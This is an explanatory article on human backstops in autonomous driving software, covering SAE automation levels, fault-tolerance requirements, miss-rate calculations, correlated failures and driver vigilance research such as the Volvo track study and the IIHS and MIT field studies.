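# Should autonomous driving software rely on a human backstop? Fault-tolerant design, human monitors and safety standards

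## What does it mean for driving software to rely on a human?

Autonomous driving software does some or all of the work of driving a car. It detects the car's surroundings through cameras, radar and other sensors, plans a path, and steers, accelerates and brakes. No developer expects it to do this perfectly, because sensors break, snow covers lane markings, and the software sometimes misinterprets something a person would have understood at a glance. Before the car carries anyone on a public road, the developer therefore has to decide who or what takes over when the software can't handle a situation. This may be a person in the driver's seat or a second set of equipment in the car. The choice determines how good the software has to be and what the people in the car are free to do.

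A human backstop is a person the design relies on to act in time to keep the car safe when the software fails or reaches its limits. Not everyone in or near an automated car has this role, and treating them all alike causes much confusion about these cars.

### The driving task and its fallback

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known in the industry as J3016 and published by SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. It starts with the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include choosing the destination or the route.

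The "fallback" is what happens when the software can no longer drive, either because something in the car has failed or because the car is leaving the conditions the software can handle. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate functions, and a system may be capable of one without the other. For example, software that drives well in a motorway traffic jam may be unable to get past a crash scene on its own, or to bring the car to safety after losing a radar.

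The software's operational design domain is the set of conditions its developer designs it for, which can include road type, speed, weather, time of day and geography. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A narrow domain makes the problem much easier, which is why driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have existed for decades. On open roads, changing conditions can take a car outside its domain during a drive. A motorway system that needs visible lane lines might cope with a short worn stretch by following a digital map and the vehicle ahead, but fail to cope with a longer one.

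When a trip cannot or should not continue, the aim is to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the chance of a crash. Ideally, the car stops on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. It may also stop in its lane of travel, where some risk remains, especially if the lane is fast. Software that performs the fallback ends it by stopping the car, whereas a person who performs it can often keep driving.

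### Who notices, and who acts

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation anywhere a competent human could drive). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here, and two questions are enough to tell them apart.

| Level | Who notices that something is wrong? | Who acts on it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial automation) | The driver | The driver |
| 3 (conditional automation) | The software, which issues a request; the user must also notice obvious vehicle failures | The user |
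| 4 (high automation) | The software | The software |

A Level 2 system controls both steering and speed, but it cannot recognise some events on the road. The driver must watch for these constantly and take over immediately, often with no warning. This is also true of more capable Level 2 systems. According to Origo's *Megdöbbentő döntést hozott az ENSZ, az autók átvehetik az irányítást az emberektől!* (2026), a Hungarian news report, a United Nations working party on vehicle rules made decisions in January 2026 that would let such cars start overtaking or change lanes without the driver's prior approval. The driver remains responsible for the consequences.

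At Level 3 the software performs the whole driving task inside its operational design domain, and the person may stop watching the road. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's guide to the levels, *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, names Honda as the first manufacturer to sell such a car, in 2021, followed by Mercedes-Benz in 2023. When the software detects a fault or nears the edge of its domain, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. Even without a request, the person must react to failures that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a tyre blowing out.

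Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves where the shoulder is clear. They are still classed as Level 3 because they need the person on roads without a shoulder. Some can also stop in their lane if the person never responds. SAE International calls this "failure mitigation" and distinguishes it from the fallback, which is the person's job at Level 3.

At Level 4 the car performs the fallback itself, and the person inside is a passenger who may be asleep. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's robotaxis as the present-day example. A Level 4 car may still prompt somebody to drive when its motorway section ends, but if nobody responds, it brings itself to a minimal risk condition. The same is true at Level 5, except that the car is not limited to an operational design domain. Kommersant counted no system that had reached Level 5 by early 2026.

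These levels record what the manufacturer intends, which no set of tests can establish from outside. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the person designated to respond. A level therefore indicates what the developer has assumed about the human, but not whether that assumption is sound. SAE International states that a level implies no judgment of safety. A system that occasionally needs a remote person to perform the fallback is Level 3, but this does not by itself show that the system is unsafe.

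### Faults, errors and failures

So far, "failure" has covered several things that engineers separate. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish a fault (the cause), an error (a wrong state inside the system) and a failure (a departure from correct service that the system's user can perceive).

Suppose a bump in a car park twists a car's front radar by a few degrees. The twisted mount is a fault, but it has no effect on an empty road, so engineers would call it dormant. Later a lorry brakes ahead, and the radar places it in the neighbouring lane. The software now has a false picture of the road, which is called an error. Unless the camera corrects that picture in time, the car does not slow down, which is called a failure.

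A person watching from the driver's seat does not see the twisted mount or the false picture. The first sign is usually that the car is not slowing when it should, and by then some of the time for braking has gone. The software has failed whether or not the driver brakes in time, but the combined system of car and driver fails only if the driver does not. Developers have this combined system in mind when they rely on a human.

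The same failure can occur when nothing is broken. Suppose the radar is straight and the camera clean, but a trailer is lying on its side across the lane, and the software, which has learned to recognise vehicles from behind, does not treat it as an obstacle. This is a functional insufficiency, a limit in what the software can perceive or decide that causes danger even though every part works as built. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the standard ISO 21448, covers such hazards, whether caused by an incomplete specification or by the limited performance of a component. BSI, the British standards body, distinguishes them from the system failures covered by ISO 26262.

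A car can detect a dead radar fairly easily and then request help. But software that has misread a trailer may have no internal sign that anything is wrong, in which case it issues no request. A person waiting for a request then provides no protection, unless the software can recognise the limits of its own perception. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to catch such errors by watching for them. SAE International does not count a Level 2 system's momentary lapses as system failures when they stem from the limits of its design, because dealing with them is part of the driver's ordinary work.

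### Four jobs for a person

The supervising driver of a Level 2 car has to notice from the road and the car's behaviour that something is going wrong, without being alerted, and then decide what to do and do it.

A safety operator has the same duty under different conditions. The operator is a trained employee who supervises a test vehicle or robotaxi from inside it, usually while the developer works towards removing the person altogether. A car designed for Level 4 is still classed as Level 4 with an operator aboard, because the level follows the intended product, but the operator's attention is just as necessary in the meantime. Business Standard's *In self-driving cars, human drivers come up short*, a Reuters report from 2018, describes both jobs. Uber had a human driver at the wheel while it tested a driverless system intended for commercial service, and Tesla's Autopilot was running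 in a car that any consumer could buy.

The fallback-ready user of a Level 3 car must respond to a request to take over. SAE International compares this to noticing a telephone ring, which people can do without monitoring the telephone. For most of the trip this is easier than supervising the car, but it may be harder when the request comes, because the person may know nothing about the traffic outside.

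A remote assistant advises the software, which still does all the driving. For example, if the car stops for a large object in its lane, the assistant can look through the car's cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the car that it may proceed. If a remote person has to steer or brake, that is remote driving, and a design that needs remote driving as its fallback is Level 3 even with nobody in the car.

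### Added protection and relied-on protection

Whether the person is a backstop depends on whether the car would be acceptably safe without them, not on which of these job titles they hold. In some designs it would be, and the human adds a further layer of protection. In others, because a human is present, the developer has allowed the software to be less safe than it would otherwise have had to be.

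Suppose two developers put equally attentive drivers behind the wheel. The first developer's software makes a dangerous error about once in a million hours, which the developer considers good enough for a car with nobody watching. The second developer's software makes one every hundred hours, which the developer considers acceptable because the driver will catch nearly all of them. (These figures are invented.) If both drivers look at their phones for ten minutes, the chance of a dangerous error in that time is about one in six million in the first car and one in six hundred in the second. A passer-by could not tell the cars apart, because the difference lies in each developer's argument for safety. Removing the driver from that argument and checking whether it still holds shows whether the software relies on a human.

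Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* makes a similar distinction in terms a car owner could use. It separates trips on which a person must drive when prompted "in order to maintain safety" from trips on which the prompt serves only to reach the destination. The sleeping passenger in a Level 4 motorway car is on the second kind of trip, because failing to wake would only make them late.

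Automatic emergency braking shows how a design can slide from one condition to the other. J3016 leaves this feature, which brakes hard when a collision is imminent, outside its levels because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. Suppose a developer tests driving software with an operator at the wheel and leaves emergency braking on. If both the software and the operator miss a pedestrian, the brakes may still prevent the collision or at least reduce its speed. But emergency braking also reacts to false alarms, and braking hard for no reason makes the ride unpleasant and may cause a rear-end collision. With an operator on board, the developer may be tempted to switch the feature off. Doing so makes the ride smoother but leaves the operator, whose assigned duties have not changed, as the last safeguard against a crash when the software makes an error.

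Uber relied on a human operator in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Freethink's *Emergency braking was disabled during self-driving Uber fatality* quotes federal investigators as saying, "The vehicle operator is relied on to intervene and take action."

Switching off a factory braking system does not always involve this kind of trade. In a vehicle built for driverless use, the driving software itself handles emergency braking, so a separate system may be redundant. But if a person replaces the factory system, the developer has moved a safety requirement from the machine to the human and should show that the human can meet it.

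Relying on people is not improper in itself, since every ordinary car relies completely on its driver. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence" and call a system dependable when trust in it can be justified. If driving software relies on a human backstop, that justification has to cover the human as well as the software.

Engineers and companies give three broad answers. Some would keep a person supervising until the software has proved itself, roughly as Tesla has done with its customers' cars. Others would let the person stop supervising until they get a request to take over, as Level 3 manufacturers do. A third group would design the software from the start to work without a human backstop, as Waymo has done for its passengers. A column in Communications of the ACM urges this approach, arguing that an ordinary motorist busy with something else cannot be expected to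 take over within a fraction of a second.

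## When does a backup count in a fault-tolerant design?

A design is fault-tolerant if it keeps working correctly, or at least safely, after one of its parts develops a fault. A human backstop is a form of fault tolerance, which Avižienis and colleagues list as one of four ways to make a system dependable, alongside preventing faults, removing them, and forecasting how many remain.

A spare makes a design fault-tolerant only if it can take over when the main system fails. Suppose a hospital keeps a diesel generator in the basement for power cuts. The generator is useless if the flood that cuts the mains also fills the basement, if no sensor detects the power cut, or if it needs ten minutes to start while the ventilators have batteries for five. It may also be too small to run the operating theatres, or its fuel may have leaked away months ago without anyone checking the tank. Each of these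 problems violates a different requirement for a backup, and the same requirements apply when the backup is a person.

### Five demands on a backup

The backup must fail independently of the main system, so that a failure of one does not make a failure of the other more likely. Two identical computers running side by side protect a car against a chip wearing out, since both chips are unlikely to wear out in the same minute, but not against a programming mistake, because both run the same program and compute the same wrong answer. Such a mistake leads to a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables the main system and its backup together. Avižienis and colleagues call for channels that do the same job through separate designs, which they term design diversity, to protect against lasting design mistakes. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019), which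 pairs a main driving channel with a supervising one, also makes avoiding common-cause failures a design principle.

Someone or something must also detect the failure. A detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real failure, and making it more sensitive usually means fewer misses but more false alarms. Drivers who get frequent false alarms learn to ignore real ones, but if the detector misses a failure, the driver has to notice it unaided.

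The backup must act within the time available. Avižienis and colleagues count a correct response that arrives too late as a failure. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h and its software has not recognised a lorry standing 110 metres ahead. The car covers about 28 metres every second and needs roughly 55 metres of hard braking to stop on a dry surface, so the driver has about two seconds to notice, decide and press the pedal. Part of that time passes before the driver can see that the car is not braking.

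The backup must be able to do the main system's job, and whether it can depends on how that system fails. Designers often assume a particular kind of failure, such as a broken component that stops sending commands. A backup designed for that failure may not cope if the component sends erratic commands instead. A driver who can easily take over a car that has stopped steering may be unable to recover one that has just swerved towards a barrier. The driver also needs a clear view, controls that override the software, and enough practice to choose the right manoeuvre.

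Finally, somebody has to check that the backup is ready. An idle standby can fail months before anyone notices, so fault-tolerant computers test their spares while everything still works. Avižienis and colleagues warn that when several channels run together and the healthy ones automatically cover for a faulty one, service continues so smoothly that it can hide the gradual loss of the spares. The loss of a human backup can be hidden in a similar way, because as long as the software drives well, a car whose driver has stopped watching behaves exactly like one whose driver is alert.

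Developers can check a driver's readiness with sensors. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) describes a system that combines driver and vehicle data to detect patterns of inattention and produce a score, which can trigger a warning. But this monitor can also fail, and the designer has to decide what happens when the monitor finds that the driver is not ready. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* says that if a supervising computer fails, its failure must send the car to a minimal risk condition. If the supervisor is a person who has fallen asleep, a warning may wake them. If it doesn't, the car needs some way of reaching safety alone, because the monitor only detects that the backup is gone.

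### From errors to crashes

A driver may fail to correct an error for any of these reasons: the cause of the error also affected the driver, or the driver never noticed it, ran out of time, did the wrong thing or was not paying attention. The miss rate counts all of these together. It is the share of the software's dangerous errors that the human does not correct in time. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, multiply it by the software's own failure rate to estimate how often the car and supervisor fail together. If "dangerous" means that an error will cause a crash unless someone corrects it, the formula is:

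crash rate = rate of dangerous software errors × miss rate

The product shows what the developer is asking of the human, but it leaves out crashes that other road users cause and crashes that a driver causes by grabbing the wheel when the software was right.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the software makes one dangerous error per 1,000 miles and the driver misses 1% of them. The car then crashes once per 100,000 miles. If the developer improves the software to one dangerous error per 10,000 miles, but the driver pays less attention and misses 10%, the crash rate stays the same. Better software reduces crashes only if the miss rate grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks.

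The formula also works backwards from a target, such as no more than one crash per 500,000 miles. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a blog post Brad Templeton wrote in the weeks after the Uber crash in Tempe, gives that as the approximate rate of police-reported accidents in ordinary driving. If the software makes one dangerous error per 1,000 miles, the driver can miss no more than one error in 500, or 0.2%. If the driver can't miss fewer than 1%, the software has to improve to one dangerous error per 5,000 miles, and the driver has to stay just as alert even though errors occur a fifth as often.

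### Why the average miss rate misleads

When the formula uses the average rate at which drivers miss hazards in a representative sample of driving, it gives the right answer only if the software's errors are spread across conditions in the same proportions as the sample.

Suppose low sun causes glare during 1% of driving. The glare blinds the car's camera as well as the driver, so 10% of the software's dangerous errors occur in that 1%. The driver misses 40% of hazards in glare and 1% at other times. (These figures are again invented.) Averaged over all driving, the miss rate is 1% of 40% plus 99% of 1%, or about 1.4%. But this average understates how many of the software's errors the driver misses, because those errors are more frequent in glare. Of every 100 errors, ten occur in glare, and the driver misses four of those. The other 90 occur in normal light, where the driver misses 0.9 on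 average. The driver therefore misses 4.9% of the software's errors. With one error per 1,000 miles, the car crashes about every 20,000 miles, rather than every 72,000 or so as calculated from the average miss rate.

Avižienis and colleagues call the effectiveness of a fault-tolerance technique its coverage, which they define as the probability that the technique works given that the errors have occurred. For a human backstop, coverage is one minus the miss rate, and uneventful miles are excluded from the calculation because no errors occurred in them.

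The glare example also shows which repairs are worth making. If the developer halves the errors in normal light, total errors fall by 45%, but crashes fall by only 9%, since the driver was already catching nearly all of those errors. If the developer halves the errors in glare, total errors fall by 5%, but crashes fall by about 41%. A developer who tracks only the software's overall error rate would pick the first repair.

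Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, found the same pattern in a model of breast X-ray screening, where a computer marks suspicious areas for a human reader, who then decides whether to recall the patient. In their illustrative figures, 90% of cancers are easy cases, 10% are difficult, and the computer and reader together miss 18.9% of all cancers. Making the computer ten times less likely to miss the easy cases lowers the overall miss rate to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%, because a correct prompt makes more difference to the reader in those cases.

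They also give a general expression for the probability that a human and a machine both miss something when each examines it separately:

probability that both fail = (probability that the machine fails × probability that the human fails) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the cases that are hard for one partner are also hard for the other. It is positive if their failures tend to coincide, zero if the failures are unrelated, and negative if each partner is strong where the other is weak. In the glare example, simple multiplication accounts for 1.4 of the 4.9 crashes per 100 errors, and the covariance accounts for the other 3.5.

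When two components are very reliable, even a weak correlation between their failures can make them much more likely to fail together. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examines pairs of neural networks that process the same scene. If each fails with a small probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the chance that both fail is roughly p² + ρp. If p is one in 10,000 and the failures are uncorrelated, both networks fail together once in 100 million scenes. A correlation of only 0.01 raises that to about once in a million, a hundred times as often.

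Dependence between failures is not always the main source of risk, however. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety (2025)* modelled automated cars in which the software that chooses manoeuvres failed more often when the perception software had already failed. With the figures chosen, this dependence had little effect because perception seldom failed. Most of the danger came from bad manoeuvres when the car had seen the hazard correctly. A designer therefore has to know how often a shared difficulty arises as well as how badly it affects each part of the system.

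### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers hoped to get independent backups by having different people write the same program. In this technique, called N-version programming, several versions run in parallel on the same inputs and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and they fail independently, any two should fail together on only one in a million. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a large test of this assumption of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

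Students wrote 27 programs from a single specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide, from simulated radar reflections, whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. The instructors told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before being included in the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared their output with that of another program, which had already been tested on several million.

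The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 130 cases of joint failure. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

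One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of those cases too. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

The shared mistakes tended to be subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people into the same errors. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

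They limited their claims. The result applied to one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. It showed only that a system using extra versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that extra versions are useless. Supporters of the technique still attacked the work, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, complaining that some critics had misstated it. The subject has recently become topical again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people are experimenting with many versions of the same specification.

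The size of the effect does not apply to a human and a machine, so the student missile programs can't be used to estimate a driver's miss rate. The 27 programs received identical data and were written from the same document, whereas a driver senses the road differently from the software and interprets it with a different kind of knowledge.

The explanation carries over better, because it requires only that some situations be harder than others for both partners. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, apply it to backups that differ much more than two programs do. One of their examples is a nuclear reactor with two shutdown channels, one reading temperature and the other pressure. They consider this a good way to pursue reliability, but still expect the channels' failures to be positively correlated, because conditions that are difficult for one may also be difficult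 for the other. Forcing the channels to differ could make their failures independent or even negatively correlated, but they know of no practical way to tell how far it has succeeded, short of extensive tests of the complete system.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. For a car, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. The driver and the software came about in entirely different ways, which is a reason to hope that the miss rate is low but does not establish that it is.

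The programs in the experiment also could not react to each other. A driver watches the software for hours, forms an opinion of it, and may behave differently as a result. The driver's failures can therefore depend on the software's in a second way, which Knight and Leveson had no reason to examine.

### The case for the human

A human is nevertheless an unusually good candidate for a backup. Many faults that would disable a second computer would not affect the driver, who can still see the road after a faulty software update or the loss of the car's radar, map or electrical supply. Drivers have also spent their whole lives learning what things are and how people behave. A driver who looked at the overturned trailer from the earlier example would recognize it at once. The same driver can follow a police officer's hand signals or guess that a child is behind a ball rolling into the road, even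 if no engineer thought to write a requirement for either.

This kind of difference can matter more than a high average score. Strigini and colleagues point out that their X-ray computer could be very useful if it were especially good at finding the cancers that human readers tend to miss, even if it were much worse than them at finding the rest. By the same reasoning, a driver who is mediocre at watching a car but excellent at recognising what confuses software might be a good backstop.

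Templeton argues along these lines for safety operators, whom he calls safety drivers. He holds that the car's errors and the person's should be "reasonably independent" and sometimes even negatively correlated, because the software is most likely to get into trouble in complicated traffic, where a person pays most attention. If that is right, a developer can measure how often the car needs help and how often operators miss something, and use both figures to predict the safety of the pair. Once the pair is as safe as an ordinary driver, testing the car exposes the public to no more risk than pizza delivery does.

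We can use the formula to estimate how much that pattern would help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that busy junctions make up 10% of driving but produce half of the software's dangerous errors, and that the operator misses 0.5% of hazards there and 3% on quieter roads. The operator's average miss rate over all driving is 2.75%, but they miss only 1.75% of the software's dangerous errors, so the average understates how well they work as a backup.

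Practice also offers some support for a human backup. Templeton compares the operator to a driving instructor with a second brake pedal, and to airline pilots, who oversee an automatic system for most of a flight, though he adds that pilots usually have plenty of time to sort out a problem. He also recommends two people in each test car, one watching the road and the other mainly watching the software. The second person can watch the road while the first takes a short break, and having company makes the work less monotonous. Even a person who misses 1% of dangerous errors cuts the crash rate to a hundredth of what the software would cause alone.

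Glare is a problem for this argument because it impairs both the software and the human, however hard the human is trying. Fog and heavy spray can do the same. A second person in the car would face the same glare. The developer can reduce the overlap between human and software errors by adding a sensor that works on a different principle, such as radar, so that the software makes fewer errors in glare. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) endorses using different sensing principles but cautions that, for performance limits, designers can often minimise common causes without eliminating them.

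A negative correlation also requires the software to make its mistakes where the road looks difficult to a person, and it may not. Suppose the overturned trailer lies on a straight, empty motorway on a clear afternoon. Any driver who looks ahead will recognise it, but drivers have the least reason to look ahead on a road like this, so they may miss it too. A developer would have to find out where a particular car makes its errors to know whether the junction example or the glare example describes it better.

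Templeton also concedes that as the car gets better, its operators become more complacent and perform worse. He points out that people use ordinary cruise control without much trouble because having to step in every few miles keeps them alert. He thinks excellent software may be acceptable too. Between the two there may be a "valley of danger", where the car drives well enough to make even a professional complacent but still needs one.

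This undermines the simple way of predicting the pair's safety, even without sun glare. In the earlier example, where the software improves tenfold and the miss rate rises from 1% to 10%, a developer who kept using the old miss rate would predict one crash per million miles instead of one per 100,000. Each measurement may have been accurate when the developer made it, but the miss rate came from a car with the old software and the software's failure rate from a car with the new software.

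Koopman describes the same danger on his blog, Safe Autonomy (2019), and illustrates it with hypothetical curves. When the software fails fairly often, the supervisor expects trouble and is more likely to stay attentive. When it fails only occasionally, the supervisor is more likely to lose focus, react late or do the wrong thing, while failures are still frequent enough to be dangerous. He calls this the "valley of degraded supervision". Once the software fails very rarely, even a fairly disengaged supervisor may be enough, especially if the car detects most of its own failures and gives warning. Koopman concludes that developers should make training and vigilance checks stricter, rather than relax supervision, as a car moves from immature to moderately good.

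His curves show how the problem could arise, but he did not derive them from data. Experiments with drivers are needed to measure how far attention falls. Treating the decline as a character flaw would also be too simple. Alberdi et al. (2009), who review research on people working with computer support, object that terms like "over-reliance" can lead to the wrong remedy. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

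Templeton suggests helping operators with alerts, such as a sound whenever the car's software dismisses something as a false reading. This would expose some errors that operators could not otherwise detect until the car failed to brake. But he also notes that the alerts may come too often when nothing is wrong, and that operators who trust them may feel free to look away. The alerts can therefore make operators less ready to intervene.

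His argument gives good reasons to consider a human, but not to multiply two separately measured averages and call the result the safety of the car. Koopman and Osyk would have developers make an explicit case that the supervisor is alert and responds in time, that they manage failures adequately, and that the software fails in ways and at a frequency compatible with human supervision. Taken together with the five demands on a backup, this gives a developer who relies on a human monitor a set of questions to answer with evidence:

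- In which conditions does the software make most of its dangerous errors, and what is the human's miss rate in those same conditions? Has the developer measured it again since the software last improved?
- Which errors does the car announce, and which does the person have to notice unaided? How many false alarms does the person hear for each real one?
- For each kind of error, how many seconds pass between the first sign a person could notice and the last moment at which they could prevent the crash? How many people act within that time?
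- Can the person see enough to understand what has gone wrong, and can they override the software? Have they practised the manoeuvres they would need, including recovery from a sudden swerve?
- How does the car establish that the person is watching the road and thinking about it? How often is that check wrong, and what does the car do when nobody is ready?

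## How reliably does a watching driver catch the software's mistakes?

A human backstop's job is hardest when the car gives no warning of an error and the supervising driver or safety operator has to notice it. The miss rate varies with the error, the road and the person. Psychologists have studied similar monitoring tasks since the 1940s, and more recently researchers have tested how drivers behave in automated cars.

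### Why watching is hard

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, published the classic experiment on sustained attention in 1948, after the Royal Air Force had asked why radar operators overlooked faint signals. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps and had to report when it occasionally made a double step. The double steps became no harder to see, but the volunteers missed more of them after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

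Automation gives more and more people the job of watching software for mistakes. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023), a paper on what designers of AI assistants can learn from aviation, reports that when autopilots were first introduced in aircraft, some specialists asked whether the computers should monitor the pilots instead.

Vigilance declines within a single session and a rest restores much of it, but complacency builds up over a person's whole experience with a machine. Someone who has never seen the machine fail checks it less often and attends to other things, which works well as long as the machine keeps working. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people in a simple flight simulator steer, manage fuel and monitor an automatic system that corrected engine readings. People whose automation stayed equally reliable throughout caught far fewer of its failures than people whose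 automation alternated between more and less reliable periods. When watching the readings was their only job, people caught most of the failures. Complacency therefore seems to need a competing task, such as using a phone, which a driver who carries one can do at any time.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has similarly said that serious accidents among Tesla's customers almost always involve experienced users who have got too used to the system, according to Edward Niedermeyer's article in The Drive, *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*.

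Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants, described a further problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask a person to check the machine's work. They also leave the person with whatever was too difficult to automate. An operator who rarely controls the process by hand becomes slower and clumsier at it, and one who has not been following it closely does not know its current state. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

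Drivers probably lose skill over months or years, so experiments lasting half an hour or a few weeks can't measure the loss. They can lose situation awareness, the grasp of what is around the car and what is about to happen, within minutes, and they have little time to recover it. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits* quotes NASA psychologist Steve Casner as saying that a driver has one second when something pops up in front of the car.

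Finally, a driver who is awake, skilled and looking at the danger may still do nothing because they expect the car to deal with it.

### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars studied this last problem on a test track near Gothenburg. 76 of their volunteers supervised a Volvo that appeared to drive itself but was controlled by a second driver in the back seat. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later reviewed the video of these drives to establish when each volunteer reacted.

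For half an hour, each volunteer followed another car at up to 70 km/h. Then, as the test car came over a crest, a garbage bag or a stationary inflatable dummy car appeared in the lane about 206 metres ahead. The lead car soon hid the object again, then suddenly left the lane, revealing it about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The test car did not brake or give any warning.

Before the drive, the researchers told all 76 volunteers to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary, and gave objects in the lane as an example of something the car could not handle. Sixty volunteers heard this in classroom training, and the other 16 read it in written instructions.

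Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object, although all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. The typical driver showed surprise more than seven seconds before reaching the object and then waited. A third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked.

Afterwards, 95% of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. All 21 were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the object. The 30 who reported medium or low trust all avoided it. Drivers with high trust typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for drivers with low trust, a difference of about 16 metres at that speed.

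Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how quickly an object grows in the driver's field of view as the car approaches. A driver who expects the car to brake tolerates more of this growth before acting, and by then it may be too late. They cite an earlier experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues on adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. When it stopped working without warning, drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who knew they had to brake themselves.

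Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference to how often they crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to.

The 28% should not go into the crash-rate formula as the miss rate for ordinary driving. Each driver met one obstacle, which the car could not detect and the researchers revealed at the last moment. The drivers knew they were in an experiment, on a closed track where they may have felt safer than in traffic. With only 76 drivers, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 19% to 39%. They also rated their trust after the event, so drivers who had crashed may have remembered trusting the car more than they had. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a driver who knows the car's limits and is looking at the road will act in time.

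*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, compares drivers supervising automation with people driving for themselves. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, when the automation was on. They did not take significantly longer to look at the hazards, with one exception that the researchers suspect was a chance result. Most of the delay therefore seems to come between seeing a hazard and responding to it.

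### Attention over weeks of use

Half an hour is also too short to show how people behave once an automated car is part of their routine. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, and MIT's AgeLab lent cars to volunteers for four weeks and filmed them driving.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 people driving Volvo S90s with a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist. The researchers divided the drivers into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the project. Analysts recorded, second by second, whether a driver on a motorway was handling a phone, eating, grooming or doing something else that occupied the eyes and hands.

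All three groups did more of these things with Pilot Assist on than when they drove without it. In the first two groups, the habit grew in the second half of the month. The third group had it from the beginning. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that this group was distracted more than 30% of the time with Pilot Assist on throughout the month.

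The third group had the newest software, which gave more insistent warnings. But the researchers had also recruited these drivers for their high motorway mileage and emphasised the system's benefits more when training them, so they could not tell whether the software accounted for any of the differences between the groups.

The study gives good evidence that drivers divert their attention more when they supervise Pilot Assist, but it did not count any hazards they missed as a result. A distracted driver may still catch the software's errors, for example by eating a sandwich only on an empty road and putting it down when traffic thickens. The drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, and may have favoured stretches where they would have been tempted to eat anyway.

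### Drivers who responded every time

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT looked more directly at how drivers handled difficult situations. They studied footage of Tesla drivers who used Autopilot for 34.8% of their miles. They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found a "tricky situation" in 8,729 of them. Several people then reviewed each tricky situation until they agreed on whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time, and in every case they judged that the driver had.

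The researchers called this "functional vigilance", a term that covers both a driver's ability to notice danger and their judgment about when to let the car drive and when to take over.

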